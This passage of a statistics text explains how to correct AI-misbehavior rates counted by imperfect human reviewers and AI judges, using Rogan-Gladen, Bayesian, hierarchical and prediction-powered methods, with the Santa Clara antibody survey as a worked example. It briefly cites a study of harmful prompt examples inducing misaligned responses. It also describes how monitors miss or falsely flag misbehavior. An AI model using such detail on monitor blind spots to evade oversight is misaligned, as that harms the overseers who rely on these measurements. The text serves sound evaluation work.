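In 2014 Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel proposed a modified formula that avoids the vanishing term. In effect, it adds one imaginary flag and one imaginary pass to each half of the validation set, so no false flags in 300 become one in 302. In a simulation by Flor and colleagues, the Lang-Reiczigel interval had coverage close to 95% and, if anything, slightly above it, while coverage was well below 95% for the normal approximation and for methods that treat the error rates as known. The simulated true rates covered the whole range from 0% to 100%, so this is only indirect evidence about a rate of 0.2%. The formula in the original article has (1 + π)² where it should have (1 − π)², a misprint that Fay corrects in *prevSeSp {asht}*, the documentation of a statistics package. The misprint makes this term less than 1% too large at a true rate of 0.2%, but nine times as large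 as it should be at 50%.

### Antibodies in Santa Clara County

The most thorough comparison of intervals near zero came from a dispute about COVID-19. In April 2020, researchers tested about 3,300 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus, and 50 tested positive. They concluded that more than fifty times as many people had been infected as official figures showed. They estimated the test's specificity from 401 blood samples taken before the pandemic, two of which tested positive. The corrected estimate of prevalence was 1.2% before adjustment for who had volunteered.

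The dispute was about whether all 50 positives could be false. That would require a false-positive rate of about 1.5%, three times the measured rate. A test with a 1.5% rate would still produce two or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time, so the validation data could not rule out that rate at the usual 95% level.

DiCiccio and colleagues computed several intervals from these data and then simulated surveys of the same size to see how often each method worked.

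| Method | 95% interval | Coverage | Average length compared with the normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.3% to 2.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 |
| Simple bootstrap | 0.1% to 2.1% | 89.5% | 1.01 |
| Test inversion, approximate | 0.0% to 2.1% | 95.1% | 1.00 |
| Test inversion, guaranteed | 0.0% to 2.7% | 99.8% | 1.45 |

Test inversion builds an interval from all the possible true rates under which results as extreme as the observed ones would not be too surprising. How surprising the results would be also depends on the unknown sensitivity and specificity. The approximate version uses the sensitivity and specificity that fit the data best for each candidate rate. The guaranteed version tries every plausible combination and keeps the candidate rate if any of them makes the data unsurprising, which is why its intervals are so long.

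The approximate version is better for most purposes. Its intervals are on average no wider than those of the normal approximation, but they reach the nominal coverage because they are better positioned. Here its interval includes zero, which the two conventional methods excluded without good reason.

In the running example, a rate of zero also passes the test. If all 116 flags were false, a validation set of 1,000 would contain 10 or fewer false flags about 40% of the time. A developer who found real cases among the 116 would know that the rate isn't zero, but no one could tell that from the counts alone.

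Cai and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the Santa Clara survey, found the same weakness in simulations. With a true rate of 1.2%, a specificity of 99.6% and 371 negative samples, intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 88.6% of the time, and those from the simple bootstrap 89.8%. A guaranteed method similar to that of DiCiccio and colleagues reached 98.2%. With 3,324 negative samples, all three methods were between 94% and 98%. The additional samples also narrowed the survey's guaranteed interval, from between 0 and 2.1% to between 0.7% and 1.9%, which excludes zero.

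Unequal weights lower the simple bootstrap's coverage further, which matters for developers who oversample suspicious transcripts and then weight them down. When Cai and colleagues gave each participant the weight from the real survey, coverage at the same specificity, with 371 negative samples, fell to about 70%. A hybrid method that combined the bootstrap with test inversion kept coverage at 96%.

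### When correcting makes the estimate worse

Correcting a rate removes most of its bias but makes it unstable. Statisticians compare corrected and uncorrected rates by their mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance. Its square root is the typical total error. Fiedler reports that in 2003 the veterinary epidemiologist Matthias Greiner used an approximation, which he confirmed with simulations, to show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the uncorrected rate.

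In the running example, the correction is worthwhile. The uncorrected rate is too high by 0.96 points and hardly varies, so its typical error is also 0.96 points, compared with 0.42 for the corrected estimate. But with fewer than about 170 clean transcripts instead of 1,000, the corrected estimate would be further from the truth on average than the uncorrected rate.

Correction can also make the estimate less accurate with a larger validation set, if the raw count has little bias to remove. At a true rate of 4.8%, our reviewer's misses and false alarms cancel, so the uncorrected rate has a typical error of only 0.21 percentage points. Correcting it raises that error to 0.52 points. The corrected rate is therefore not always more accurate, but the developer can't know in advance that the true rate is 4.8%, so this is little reason to skip the correction.

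A reviewer with very high specificity matters more in practice. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.1% instead of 1%, while the true rate is still 0.2% and sensitivity is still 80%. The observed rate is then 0.26%, with a typical error of 0.08 points. Correcting it with a specificity measured on 1,000 clean transcripts gives a typical error of 0.14 points, nearly twice as much. On average, the reviewer would wrongly flag one of those 1,000 transcripts, but the actual number could be zero, one or two. Each additional flag changes the corrected estimate by about 0.12 points, which is more than the bias the developer wanted to remove.

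## Bayesian versions of the correction

The Rogan-Gladen formula can return a negative rate because it does not require the rate to be at least zero. A Bayesian analysis includes that requirement in its prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each possible true rate is before anyone counts the flags. The analysis then raises the probability of the rates that predict the data well and lowers the probability of the rest. A developer can read a best estimate, an interval or an upper limit from the resulting distribution, called the posterior.

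In 1989, Lew and Levy advised using Bayesian methods when the classical estimate is zero. In 2011, the statistician Peter Diggle proposed a Bayesian interval for tests whose sensitivity and specificity are uncertain. The Bayesian approach prevents negative rates, but when misbehavior is rare, the estimate can depend more on the prior than on the transcripts.

### The model

In the running example, the reviewer flags 116 of 10,000 transcripts from traffic. In the validation set, the reviewer flags 80 of 100 transcripts with misbehavior and passes 990 of 1,000 clean ones. The model treats each of these counts as a series of independent coin flips with an unknown chance of success, which is what a binomial distribution describes:

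flags in traffic ~ Binomial(10,000, p), where p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

real cases caught ~ Binomial(100, Se)

clean transcripts passed ~ Binomial(1,000, Sp)

The sign ~ means "follows the distribution". The first line contains the observed-rate formula from earlier, so the model makes the same assumptions about reviewer error. It only adds a connection between the three counts, so that uncertainty about any of them carries over to the estimate of the true rate.

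The second and third lines are necessary because, as Lewis and Torgerson point out, the flag count is a single number and there are three unknowns. If sensitivity is 80%, 116 flags fit a true rate of zero with a false-positive rate of 1.16% just as well as a true rate of 1.45% with no false positives.

Each unknown also needs a prior. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two settings, a and b:

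density of Beta(a, b) at x ∝ xᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹

The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a / (a + b). Under Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Beta distributions are easy to update because the observed counts are simply added to a and b. After 990 passes and 10 false flags, a uniform prior on specificity becomes Beta(991, 11). After 80 catches and 20 misses, a uniform prior on sensitivity becomes Beta(81, 21).

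### Computing the posterior

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data. The developer can compute it on a grid. The developer lists candidate true rates (0%, 0.01%, 0.02% and so on) and draws several thousand pairs of sensitivity and specificity from the two beta distributions above. For each candidate rate, the developer calculates the probability of exactly 116 flags under every pair, averages these probabilities and multiplies the average by the prior. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

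The averages already show that the counts barely distinguish between true rates from zero to 0.5%. Compared with their probability at a true rate of 0.2%, the 116 flags are about 90% as probable at zero, about 75% as probable at 0.5%, and about 7% as probable at 1%.

With a uniform prior on the true rate, the developer can use an even simpler method. They draw a specificity from Beta(991, 11), a sensitivity from Beta(81, 21) and an observed rate from Beta(117, 9885), put them into the Rogan-Gladen formula, and repeat this thousands of times. They then discard every negative result. The remaining results are draws from the posterior, apart from a small adjustment for J that makes no visible difference here.

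Ausvet's online calculator, *Simulated true prevalence estimates from survey testing with an imperfect test*, skips the last step. It turns validation counts into the same beta distributions, then applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to draws from them. This accounts for uncertainty about the test, but it simulates the classical estimate and has no prior on the true rate. For the running example, about 39% of the draws would be negative.

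The next table shows the method's results for the running example and for two lower flag counts, all using the same validation set and uniform priors.

| Flags in 10,000 | Rogan-Gladen estimate | Draws that are not negative | Posterior median | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 0.20% | 61% | 0.34% | 0.83% |
| 90 | −0.13% | 31% | 0.20% | 0.56% |
| 40 | −0.76% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.20% |

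With 116 flags, the classical interval runs from −0.62% to 1.02%, and the Bayesian one from 0 to 0.83%. With 90 flags, the classical interval runs from −0.94% to 0.69%, and the Bayesian one from 0 to 0.56%. The 0.56% limit is almost identical to the one-sided classical limit, so a developer who only wants an upper limit gains little from the Bayesian version here, although it does provide a usable distribution instead of a negative number.

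The posterior can't go below zero because the prior gives negative rates no probability. In this model, a low flag count instead raises the estimate of the reviewer's specificity. The validation set alone puts the reviewer's average false-positive rate at 1.10%. Including the 116 flags lowers that average to 0.90%, and with 90 flags it drops to 0.76%, because higher rates would have produced more flags than the reviewer raised.

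This flexibility is dangerous when the inputs are wrong. As explained earlier, a count as low as 40 flags probably means that the validation set doesn't match the traffic. The classical estimate of −0.76% makes the problem obvious. It is easy to miss in the posterior, which looks like the best result in the table because it has a median of 0.05% and the lowest upper limit. The problem does show in the draws, 99.5% of which were negative, so that percentage belongs in the report next to the posterior.

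A central 95% interval cuts off 2.5% of the posterior at each end, so it excludes zero whatever the data are. In the running example, it goes from 0.02% to 0.92%, and a reader could mistake the 0.02% for proof that some misbehavior occurred. The intervals above are the shortest that contain 95% of the posterior, and they start at zero when the data are consistent with a rate of zero.

### How far the prior decides

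Lewis and Torgerson write that a Bayesian analysis with little or no prior knowledge often gives results very close to the classical ones. That holds for common conditions, but the results differ in the running example, where the classical estimate is 0.20% and the posterior median under a uniform prior is 0.34%.

The uniform prior pulls the estimate upward. The counts are compatible with a range of roughly 0.8 points on either side of 0.2%. The prior rules out the part of that range below zero and leaves the rest untouched, so the center of what remains is higher. The prior is also a strange description of what anyone expects, because it assigns a 99% probability to true rates above 1% and a 50% probability to the model misbehaving in most of its transcripts.

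The pull is strongest for a model that never misbehaves. Such a model would typically yield 100 flags in 10,000. Combined with the 10 false flags in the validation set, this would give a posterior median of 0.24%, which is higher than the true rate in the running example.

Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *When Bayes goes bad*, using simulations with no test error. They used a popular statistics package's default prior, which is meant to be vague. With a true rate of 0.1% and small samples, the Bayesian estimates tended to be too high because most of the prior's probability lay above the true rate. The bias was gone at a true rate of 1% with 4,000 people.

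A developer could instead choose a prior concentrated near zero. The next table gives the results for the same 116 flags and validation set under four priors.

| Prior on the true rate | Prior mean | Prior's own 95% upper limit | Posterior median | Posterior 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 95% | 0.34% | 0.83% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 3.0% | 0.28% | 0.75% |
| Beta(1, 499) | 0.2% | 0.60% | 0.13% | 0.48% |
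| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.07% | 0.30% |

The posterior median varies by a factor of about five across the rows, though every row uses the same data. In the last row, the upper limit is 0.30% both before and after the reviewer reads the transcripts.

This happens because the prior carries far more information than the 10,000 transcripts with their imperfect labels. Someone who started from a uniform prior would arrive at Beta(1, 999) after reading 998 random transcripts without error and finding no misbehavior. The running example has a standard error of 0.42 percentage points, which a reviewer who made no mistakes would match after about 113 transcripts.

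A prior like this can lead the developer to miss a real problem. Suppose the developer adopted Beta(1, 999) because earlier models had behaved well, but the new model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts. The reviewer would flag about 179 of 10,000 transcripts, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate would be 1.0%. The posterior median would be 0.10%, and even the upper limit, about 0.40%, would be well below the true rate. Under the uniform prior, the median would be 0.95%.

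Lewis and Torgerson insist that anyone who uses an informative prior must be able to justify it. That is hard for AI misbehavior, since we usually measure a new model to find out whether it differs from the old ones.

### If the result is mostly prior

In the running example, the Bayesian calculation is of little use because its answer depends so heavily on the choice of prior. The counts rule out rates much above 0.8%, but they provide almost no information about where the true rate lies below that, and choosing a different prior can't supply that information.

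Publishing the results under several priors at least shows how much they depend on the prior. A reader who sees medians from 0.07% to 0.34% will not mistake any of them for a measurement. If all four priors gave nearly the same answer, the reader would know that the data had determined it. Including each prior's own upper limit, as in the table, shows whether the data contributed anything.

An upper limit is also less sensitive to the prior than a best estimate, varying by a factor of less than three in the table. The uniform prior gives the highest limit, 0.83%, which a cautious developer can report. This limit is reasonably safe because of the same bias that makes the uniform prior's best estimates poor.

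Only more data, mostly clean validation transcripts, can substantially reduce the disagreement between the priors. Suppose the developer had 63,000 clean validation transcripts and 73,000 transcripts from traffic, enough to bring each of the two main sources of error down to 0.05 percentage points. The uniform prior would then give a median of 0.20% with an upper limit of 0.32%, and Beta(1, 999) would give a median of 0.15% with an upper limit of 0.27%. The choice of prior would still matter, but the difference would be small enough to accept. If the reviewer's false-positive rate is far below the observed rate, there may be little to correct. In that case, Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest prefer to monitor the labeler's error rates instead of always applying the correction.

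### Santa Clara again

The antibody survey in Santa Clara County became the standard example for these methods. The researchers originally reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, after adjusting for who volunteered. That implied a much lower death rate per infection than estimates from elsewhere.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, fitted the model described above with uniform priors on prevalence, specificity and sensitivity. Their data were the survey's 50 positives among 3,330 people, the two false positives among 401 older samples, and 103 correct positives among 122 samples known to have antibodies. They left out the adjustment for volunteers. The shortest 95% interval for prevalence ran from 0 to 1.8%. A plot of the simulated values of prevalence against specificity showed that most of the uncertainty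 about prevalence came from uncertainty about specificity.

The lower end of that interval is less reliable than it looks. Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, ran the same model on the same data with more simulation draws and got an interval from 0.09% to 1.8%. The posterior has so little probability close to zero that starting the interval at zero or slightly above makes almost no difference to its length, so whether it includes exactly zero matters little.

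The survey team then collected more validation data, bringing the total to 3,308 correct negatives among 3,324 samples and 130 correct positives among 157. In the blog post *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study*, Gelman (2020) fitted the same model to both sets of data. The central 95% interval narrowed from 0.1%–1.9% with the first data to 0.7%–1.9% with the enlarged data. The narrower interval matches the guaranteed interval of Cai and colleagues, which uses no prior. Two very different procedures therefore give the same interval once there are enough clean samples, at least if specificity was the same everywhere.

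Baxter (2020), in *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, built on Diggle's approach and found that the posterior for the first data had an odd second peak at zero. With uniform priors on the error rates, his interval ran from 0.09% to 3.51%, higher than the others because he did adjust for who had volunteered. He then replaced the uniform prior on the false-positive rate with Beta(1, 99), which has the same effect as adding 98 clean samples that all tested negative. The second peak almost disappeared, and the interval became 0.27% to 3.63%.

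Much of that peak seems to come from a shortcut in his formula. Baxter draws a false-positive rate from the validation data, computes a full distribution for the prevalence given that rate, and then averages these distributions with equal weight. About 6% of his draws have a false-positive rate above 1.5%, at which false alarms alone would be expected to produce at least 50 positives. For those draws, the prevalence distribution is concentrated near zero. The full model gives them less weight because they make a count of only 50 less probable. The shortcut would distort the result much more in the running example, where the false-positive rate exceeds the observed rate in well over a third of the draws.

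### When specificity varies between studies

The interval of 0.7% to 1.9% depends on treating the 13 studies in the enlarged validation data as one, but their false positive rates seem too different for that. One study had no false positives in 1,102 samples, while another had two in 31. Seven of the studies had none in a combined 2,412 samples, and the other six had 16 in 912, or 1.8%.

If specificity varies that much, the average over 13 studies is not the specificity of the fourteenth, the survey itself. Gelman and Carpenter handle this with a hierarchical model, in which each study has its own specificity and all of them come from a common distribution:

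logit(Spⱼ) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(Sp / (1 − Sp)). It converts a number between 0 and 1 into one that can take any value, as a normal distribution requires. The mean μ describes the typical study, and σ describes how much studies differ. If σ is zero, every study has the same specificity and pooling them is right. If σ is very large, the other studies provide almost no information about the new one. The model estimates σ from the data and pools the studies to a degree between these extremes, which statisticians call partial pooling. It models sensitivity the same way.

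Gelman and Carpenter first used weak priors that let the studies differ a lot. The estimated μ was 5.54 and σ was 1.62, meaning about two-thirds of new studies would have a false-positive rate between 0.08% and 1.9%. In the survey, 1.5% of participants tested positive, which is within that range, so all 50 positives could be false. Yet the 95% interval for prevalence now extended up to 16%.

The 16% came from uncertainty about sensitivity. Only three studies had measured it, and they found 92%, 73% and 71%, which are too few results to show how much it varies. The model therefore allowed for the possibility that the survey's own test had caught as few as 6.5% of infected people. If a test misses nearly all infected people, many people can be infected even though few test positive.

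Gelman and Carpenter did not believe that, so they tightened the priors on both σ's. With a typical sensitivity, the new prior implied that about two-thirds of studies would have sensitivities between 78% and 87%. The interval for prevalence shrank to 0.1% to 2.1%. When they tried a range of priors, the median hardly changed, but the upper end of the interval was barely constrained unless the prior kept sensitivity from varying too much across studies.

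Gelman and Vehtari later added a diagnostic that compares how strongly an estimate responds to reweighting the prior and to reweighting the data. Under the weak priors, the prevalence estimate responded about eight times as strongly to the priors on average sensitivity and specificity as to the survey's 50 positives. A developer can run the same check before publishing a corrected rate.

Gelman and Carpenter anticipate the objection that such an analysis depends too much on its priors to be useful. They reply that any reasonable analysis of these data depends on the same assumptions, stated or not. Pooling the studies amounts to setting σ to exactly zero, which is a stronger assumption than any of their priors. This is a good answer to someone who prefers the pooled interval, but it doesn't make the wide interval more informative. They conclude that the survey gives no strong evidence about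 how many people were infected, though they add that nobody thinks the true number was zero.

*Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) notes that the Bayesian intervals for Santa Clara agree with its own analysis only if the test's true false-positive rate was close to the estimated 0.5%. A hierarchical model widens the interval to allow for differences as large as those seen in earlier studies, but a new setting can differ by more than any of those studies did.

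The same structure suits a developer with several reviewers or several products. If five reviewers have each read 200 clean transcripts, their separate false-positive rates are too noisy to use, but pooling them completely would hide a reviewer who flags far more than the others. *Skewed Score* (2025) therefore applies partial pooling to human and automated graders. Estimates for graders with few observations borrow information from the rest, while unusually strict or lenient graders still stand out. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) also give the human annotators a sensitivity and a specificity and treat the correctness of each answer as unknown, which is more honest than assuming the human labels are true. When two people labeled the same answers to trivia questions, their agreement was high but not perfect, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect)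 of 0.88 on one set and 0.75 on a set of ambiguous questions.

However, a model with more structure can go wrong in new ways. Kuh and colleagues analyzed antibody tests from 4,799 blood donors in Melbourne, of whom 77 tested positive. The test had wrongly flagged 3 of 800 older samples. Their model let prevalence vary by area, age, sex and other characteristics, and every time they added a characteristic, the estimated prevalence in the whole population fell. The decline disappeared when they took the test's errors out of the model. They traced it to feedback between the part of the model that estimated prevalence and the part that estimated the test's errors. Each added characteristic made the combined prior on prevalence stronger. This shifted the estimate of specificity, which lowered the estimate of prevalence.

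When a condition is rare, even a small shift in specificity can change the estimated overall rate. A developer who adds product, language and user type to a statistical model of misbehavior should therefore check whether the overall rate drifts with each addition. If it does, the cause may be the priors rather than the transcripts.

### Sixty thousand tests in Spain

These methods are still needed when the sample is large. Spain's ENE-COVID survey tested more than 61,000 people for antibodies. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) used it to compare methods in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*. They didn't have the exact counts, so they assumed that 3,054 of 61,075 people (5%) had tested positive. They also ignored the survey's weights.

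The survey's report gave the test a sensitivity of 82.1% (interval 69.6% to 91.1%) and a specificity of 100% (interval 96.5% to 100%). Testing about 100 clean samples without a false positive would give that specificity interval.

If the error rates were exactly right, the correction would give 0.05 / 0.821, or 6.1%, and the large sample would make the interval narrow, from about 5.9% to 6.3%. The interval for the uncorrected rate would be 4.8% to 5.2%. The two intervals don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong, though both look precise. At the lower end of the specificity range, the corrected estimate would be (0.05 − 0.035) / (0.821 − 0.035), or 1.9%.

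The Bayesian interval accounts for this uncertainty and is much wider. Izbicki and colleagues say it includes values that correspond to very different stages of the epidemic. They regard the width as correct, since the share of positive tests alone can't determine the prevalence.

### How often Bayesian intervals are right

A 95% posterior interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, which does not guarantee 95% coverage. Flor and colleagues used a simulation to test whether it has that coverage. They drew 1,000 combinations of true prevalence, sensitivity, specificity and sample sizes, and simulated 1,000 data sets for each. Sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 100%. The validation studies had between 50 and 5,000 samples for each error rate, and the surveys had between 50 and 2,000 participants.

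They gave the Bayesian method a uniform prior on prevalence and measured how often its shortest 95% interval contained the true value. Coverage was close to 95%, with deviations spread evenly above and below, and the intervals were slightly shorter than the Lang-Reiczigel ones. The posterior mean was also a slightly better point estimate than the Rogan-Gladen formula. The difference was clearest when the formula gave a negative value. Setting that estimate to zero can only err by being too low, while the Bayesian errors were roughly balanced in both directions.

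Flor and colleagues recommend the Bayesian method over the traditional ones, and their evidence is convincing for common conditions. But their test favored the Bayesian method, because they drew the true prevalence from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior. When true values are drawn from the prior, a 95% posterior interval has 95% coverage on average by construction. AI misbehavior rates are not spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and only about one in 500 of the combinations in their test would have had a true prevalence of 0.2% or less.

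In the running example, the interval from the uniform prior contains the true rate of 0.2% roughly 98% of the time, so it errs on the cautious side. But an interval from a prior concentrated near zero can miss the true rate entirely if the prior is wrong, as happened with the model whose misbehavior rate was 1%.

Coverage also depends on the binomial lines of the model, which assume that every verdict is independent, and it can be very poor when that assumption fails. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven language models to judge the same answers ten times each and fitted a Bayesian model that estimates error rates from the pattern of repeated verdicts, without human labels. When a version of the model treated the repeats as independent, its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate (our false-positive rate)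 contained the value calculated from human labels in none of 42 settings.

The judges mostly repeated their own verdicts, so on the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ten verdicts on the same item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. When Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for this correlation, coverage on that part rose to 90%. A developer who has an AI judge read 100 clean transcripts ten times each should therefore not enter 1,000 clean cases into the model. With correlations like these, the equivalent number of independent cases would be between about 107 and 181.

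## Correcting an AI judge against human labels

No team can read a million transcripts, so an AI judge labels all of them and people label a small sample. The developer compares the judge's labels with the human labels on that sample, works out the judge's error rates, and uses them to correct the count of misbehavior.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how harmful examples in a prompt can make a language model misbehave, checked its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, this way. People labeled 320 of the responses the judge had scored. Its sensitivity was 85.1%, its specificity 98.9% and its precision 93.0%. These figures fit a sample with 47 misaligned responses, of which the judge caught 40, and 273 acceptable ones, of which it wrongly flagged 3. The judge's error rates are close to those of the human reviewer in the running example. If only 0.2% of responses were misaligned, its precision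 would fall to about 13%.

The judge's sensitivity was lower in the study's other experiments. An independent rater checked 80 responses from those experiments, confirmed all 14 of the judge's flags and found 20 failures the judge had missed, which implies a sensitivity of about 41%. The 80 included some deliberately chosen borderline cases, which may explain part of the drop.

### The plug-in correction

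Lee and colleagues put the judge's measured error rates into the Rogan-Gladen formula and compute the confidence interval with the Lang-Reiczigel method. For the running example, with 116 flags and a validation set of 1,100 transcripts, the interval runs from 0 to 0.96%. In their simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every true value they tried.

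They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and a tenth of the human votes used to measure its errors, the uncorrected win rates put all six models in the right order in none of 100 random splits of the data, while the corrected rates did so in 37. With GPT-4.1, a better judge for this purpose, correction made the ranking worse: the uncorrected order was right in 86 splits and the corrected one in 46. With four times as many human votes, correction improved the ranking, and the corrected order was right in 75 splits compared with 61 for the uncorrected one.

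In Lee and colleagues' notation, a "positive" is a correct answer, so their sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, which corresponds to our specificity. The formula works under either convention, but not if the two are mixed. If a developer entered the running example's observed rate of 1.158% with sensitivity and specificity swapped, the result would be −24%. Their published code sets negative estimates to zero, so the developer would see a misbehavior rate of 0% and no warning.

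Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of human labels between the two classes. The developer labels a small pilot set, for example ten transcripts of each kind, to get rough error rates. With misbehavior as the positive class, their rule is then

clean labels / misbehavior labels ≈ (1 / observed rate − 1) × √(false-positive rate / miss rate)

A judge that catches 90% of misbehavior and wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts will flag 2.176% of traffic when the true rate is 0.2%. The rule then gives 45 × √0.2, or about 20 clean transcripts for each one with misbehavior. The best ratio is about 230 to 1. The rule falls short because it uses the observed rate, which here is about eleven times the true rate. With 10,000 labels, though, the standard error is 0.16 percentage points under either split, because nearly all the labels go to clean transcripts in both.

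### What the corrected figure measures

Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, so their correction reproduces any mistakes in those labels. In the running example, even a perfect correction returns the reviewers' rate of 1.16% rather than the true rate of 0.2%.

Suppose the judge just described reads a million transcripts, 2,000 of which contain misbehavior. The next table shows how its verdicts would compare with those of our usual reviewer, whose sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 99%, if the two made mistakes independently.

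| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags | 1,640 | 9,940 | 11,580 |
| Reviewer passes | 20,120 | 968,300 | 988,420 |
| Total | 21,760 | 978,240 | 1,000,000 |

Measured against the reviewer, the judge's sensitivity is 1,640 / 11,580, or 14.2%, although it really catches 90% of the misbehavior. About 86% of the reviewer's flags are false, and the judge rightly passes nearly all of those transcripts. Its measured specificity is 97.96%. The first correction turns the judge's rate into the reviewer's:

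(0.02176 + 0.979644 − 1) / (0.141589 + 0.979644 − 1) = 0.001404 / 0.121233 = 1.158%

A second correction, with the reviewer's own error rates, turns the reviewer's rate into the true one:

(0.01158 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00158 / 0.79 = 0.2%

The second step requires the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, which can be estimated only from more careful reference labels. It also brings back the uncertainty about the reviewer's specificity (0.40 points with 1,000 clean validation transcripts), which having the judge read more transcripts doesn't reduce.

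The two steps work even if the judge and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the judge also flags half of the clean transcripts that the reviewer wrongly flags, while its overall false-positive rate stays at 2%. Its measured sensitivity rises from 14% to 56%, though it finds no more misbehavior. The first step still gives 1.158%, and the second still gives 0.2%.

The procedure gives the wrong answer when the developer reuses the judge's measured agreement rates on traffic with a different true rate. The judge's agreement with a fallible reviewer depends on what share of the reviewer's flags are correct, and that share changes with the true rate. If the true rate doubles to 0.4%, the judge flags 2.352% of transcripts. With the old agreement rates, the first step estimates that the reviewer would flag 2.6%, though the reviewer would have flagged only 1.3%. The second step then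 gives an estimate of 2.0%, five times the true rate.

To avoid this, the developer has to recover the judge's error rates against the truth. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, extend their version of the correction to imperfect human reviewers. In our example, about 13.8% of the reviewer's flagged transcripts and 0.04% of the rest contain misbehavior, which gives two equations if the errors are independent:

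0.1416 = 0.138 × Se + 0.862 × (1 − Sp)

0.0204 = 0.0004 × Se + 0.9996 × (1 − Sp)

Solving them returns the judge's real sensitivity of 90% and false-positive rate of 2%, but this relies on the independence assumption. For the judge that shares the reviewer's mistakes, the same calculation gives a sensitivity of about 390%. Having experts label the judge's validation set directly is simpler and safer, and requires only one correction. The rest of this section assumes that they have.

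### Adjusting the human count instead

The Rogan-Gladen approach starts from the judge's count and corrects it. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, can be read the other way round. It takes the rate in the human-labeled sample and adjusts it for whether the sample looks typical to the judge:

estimate = human rate in sample + (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in sample)

The sample has to be random. If it happens to contain a larger share of suspicious transcripts than the traffic as a whole, the judge will flag a larger share of it, and the formula lowers the estimate. The judge's average error cancels because it appears in both of the judge's rates. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method. In all of the paper's applications, the interval from uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

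Suppose experts label 10,000 random transcripts and find 20 with misbehavior. The judge flags 2.18% of the million transcripts but 2.30% of the sample. PPI gives 0.20% + 2.18% − 2.30%, or 0.08%. If the judge had flagged 2.40% of the sample, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate would have been −0.02%. PPI can therefore fall below zero, as the Rogan-Gladen estimator can. The judge's false alarms are ten times as common as real cases, so chance variation in the number of false alarms can exceed the number of cases the experts find.

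A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the expert labels. When the judge reads far more transcripts than the experts do, the best λ is close to the share of flagged transcripts that contain real misbehavior minus the same share among unflagged transcripts. For our judge, λ is about 0.08 (8.27% − 0.02%), and PPI++ lowers the estimate only from 0.20% to 0.19%.

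### Correcting with predictive values

The same sample can answer a more direct question, which is how many flagged and unflagged transcripts are real cases. The developer multiplies each share by the size of its group and adds the results:

0.02176 × 0.0827 + 0.97824 × 0.0002 = 0.2%

The weighted recheck described earlier as a remedy for verification bias is the same calculation. It needs neither sensitivity nor specificity, and it can't give a negative result.

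Chen, Lu and colleagues show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, when the human labels are a random sample, their "efficient" estimator has the smallest possible variance in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, this estimator amounts to correction by predictive values. PPI++ with the best weight has the same large-sample variance, ordinary PPI has a higher variance, and Rogan-Gladen's is higher still unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. For judges with 60% sensitivity and specificity, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

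They found the same order on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with people labeling a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for ordinary PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. An interval 96 points wide rules out almost no win rates. However, the sample had only 40 to 50 human labels, and the judges were poor, with J between about 0.14 and 0.46.

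When misbehavior is rare, a developer can estimate its rate much more precisely by using the judge's verdicts to choose which transcripts to label than by choosing them at random. With 10,000 expert labels, the best split for our judge is about 3,000 flagged transcripts and 7,000 unflagged ones. The standard error is then 0.020 points, compared with 0.045 for 10,000 random labels without a judge. Matching that precision without a judge would take about 50,000 random labels. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the cases the judge missed. The 7,000 unflagged transcripts would contain only one or two of these on average, and each would add 0.014 points to the estimate. There is about a one-in-four chance of finding none, but the estimate would then usually be near 0.18%, which is close to the true rate.

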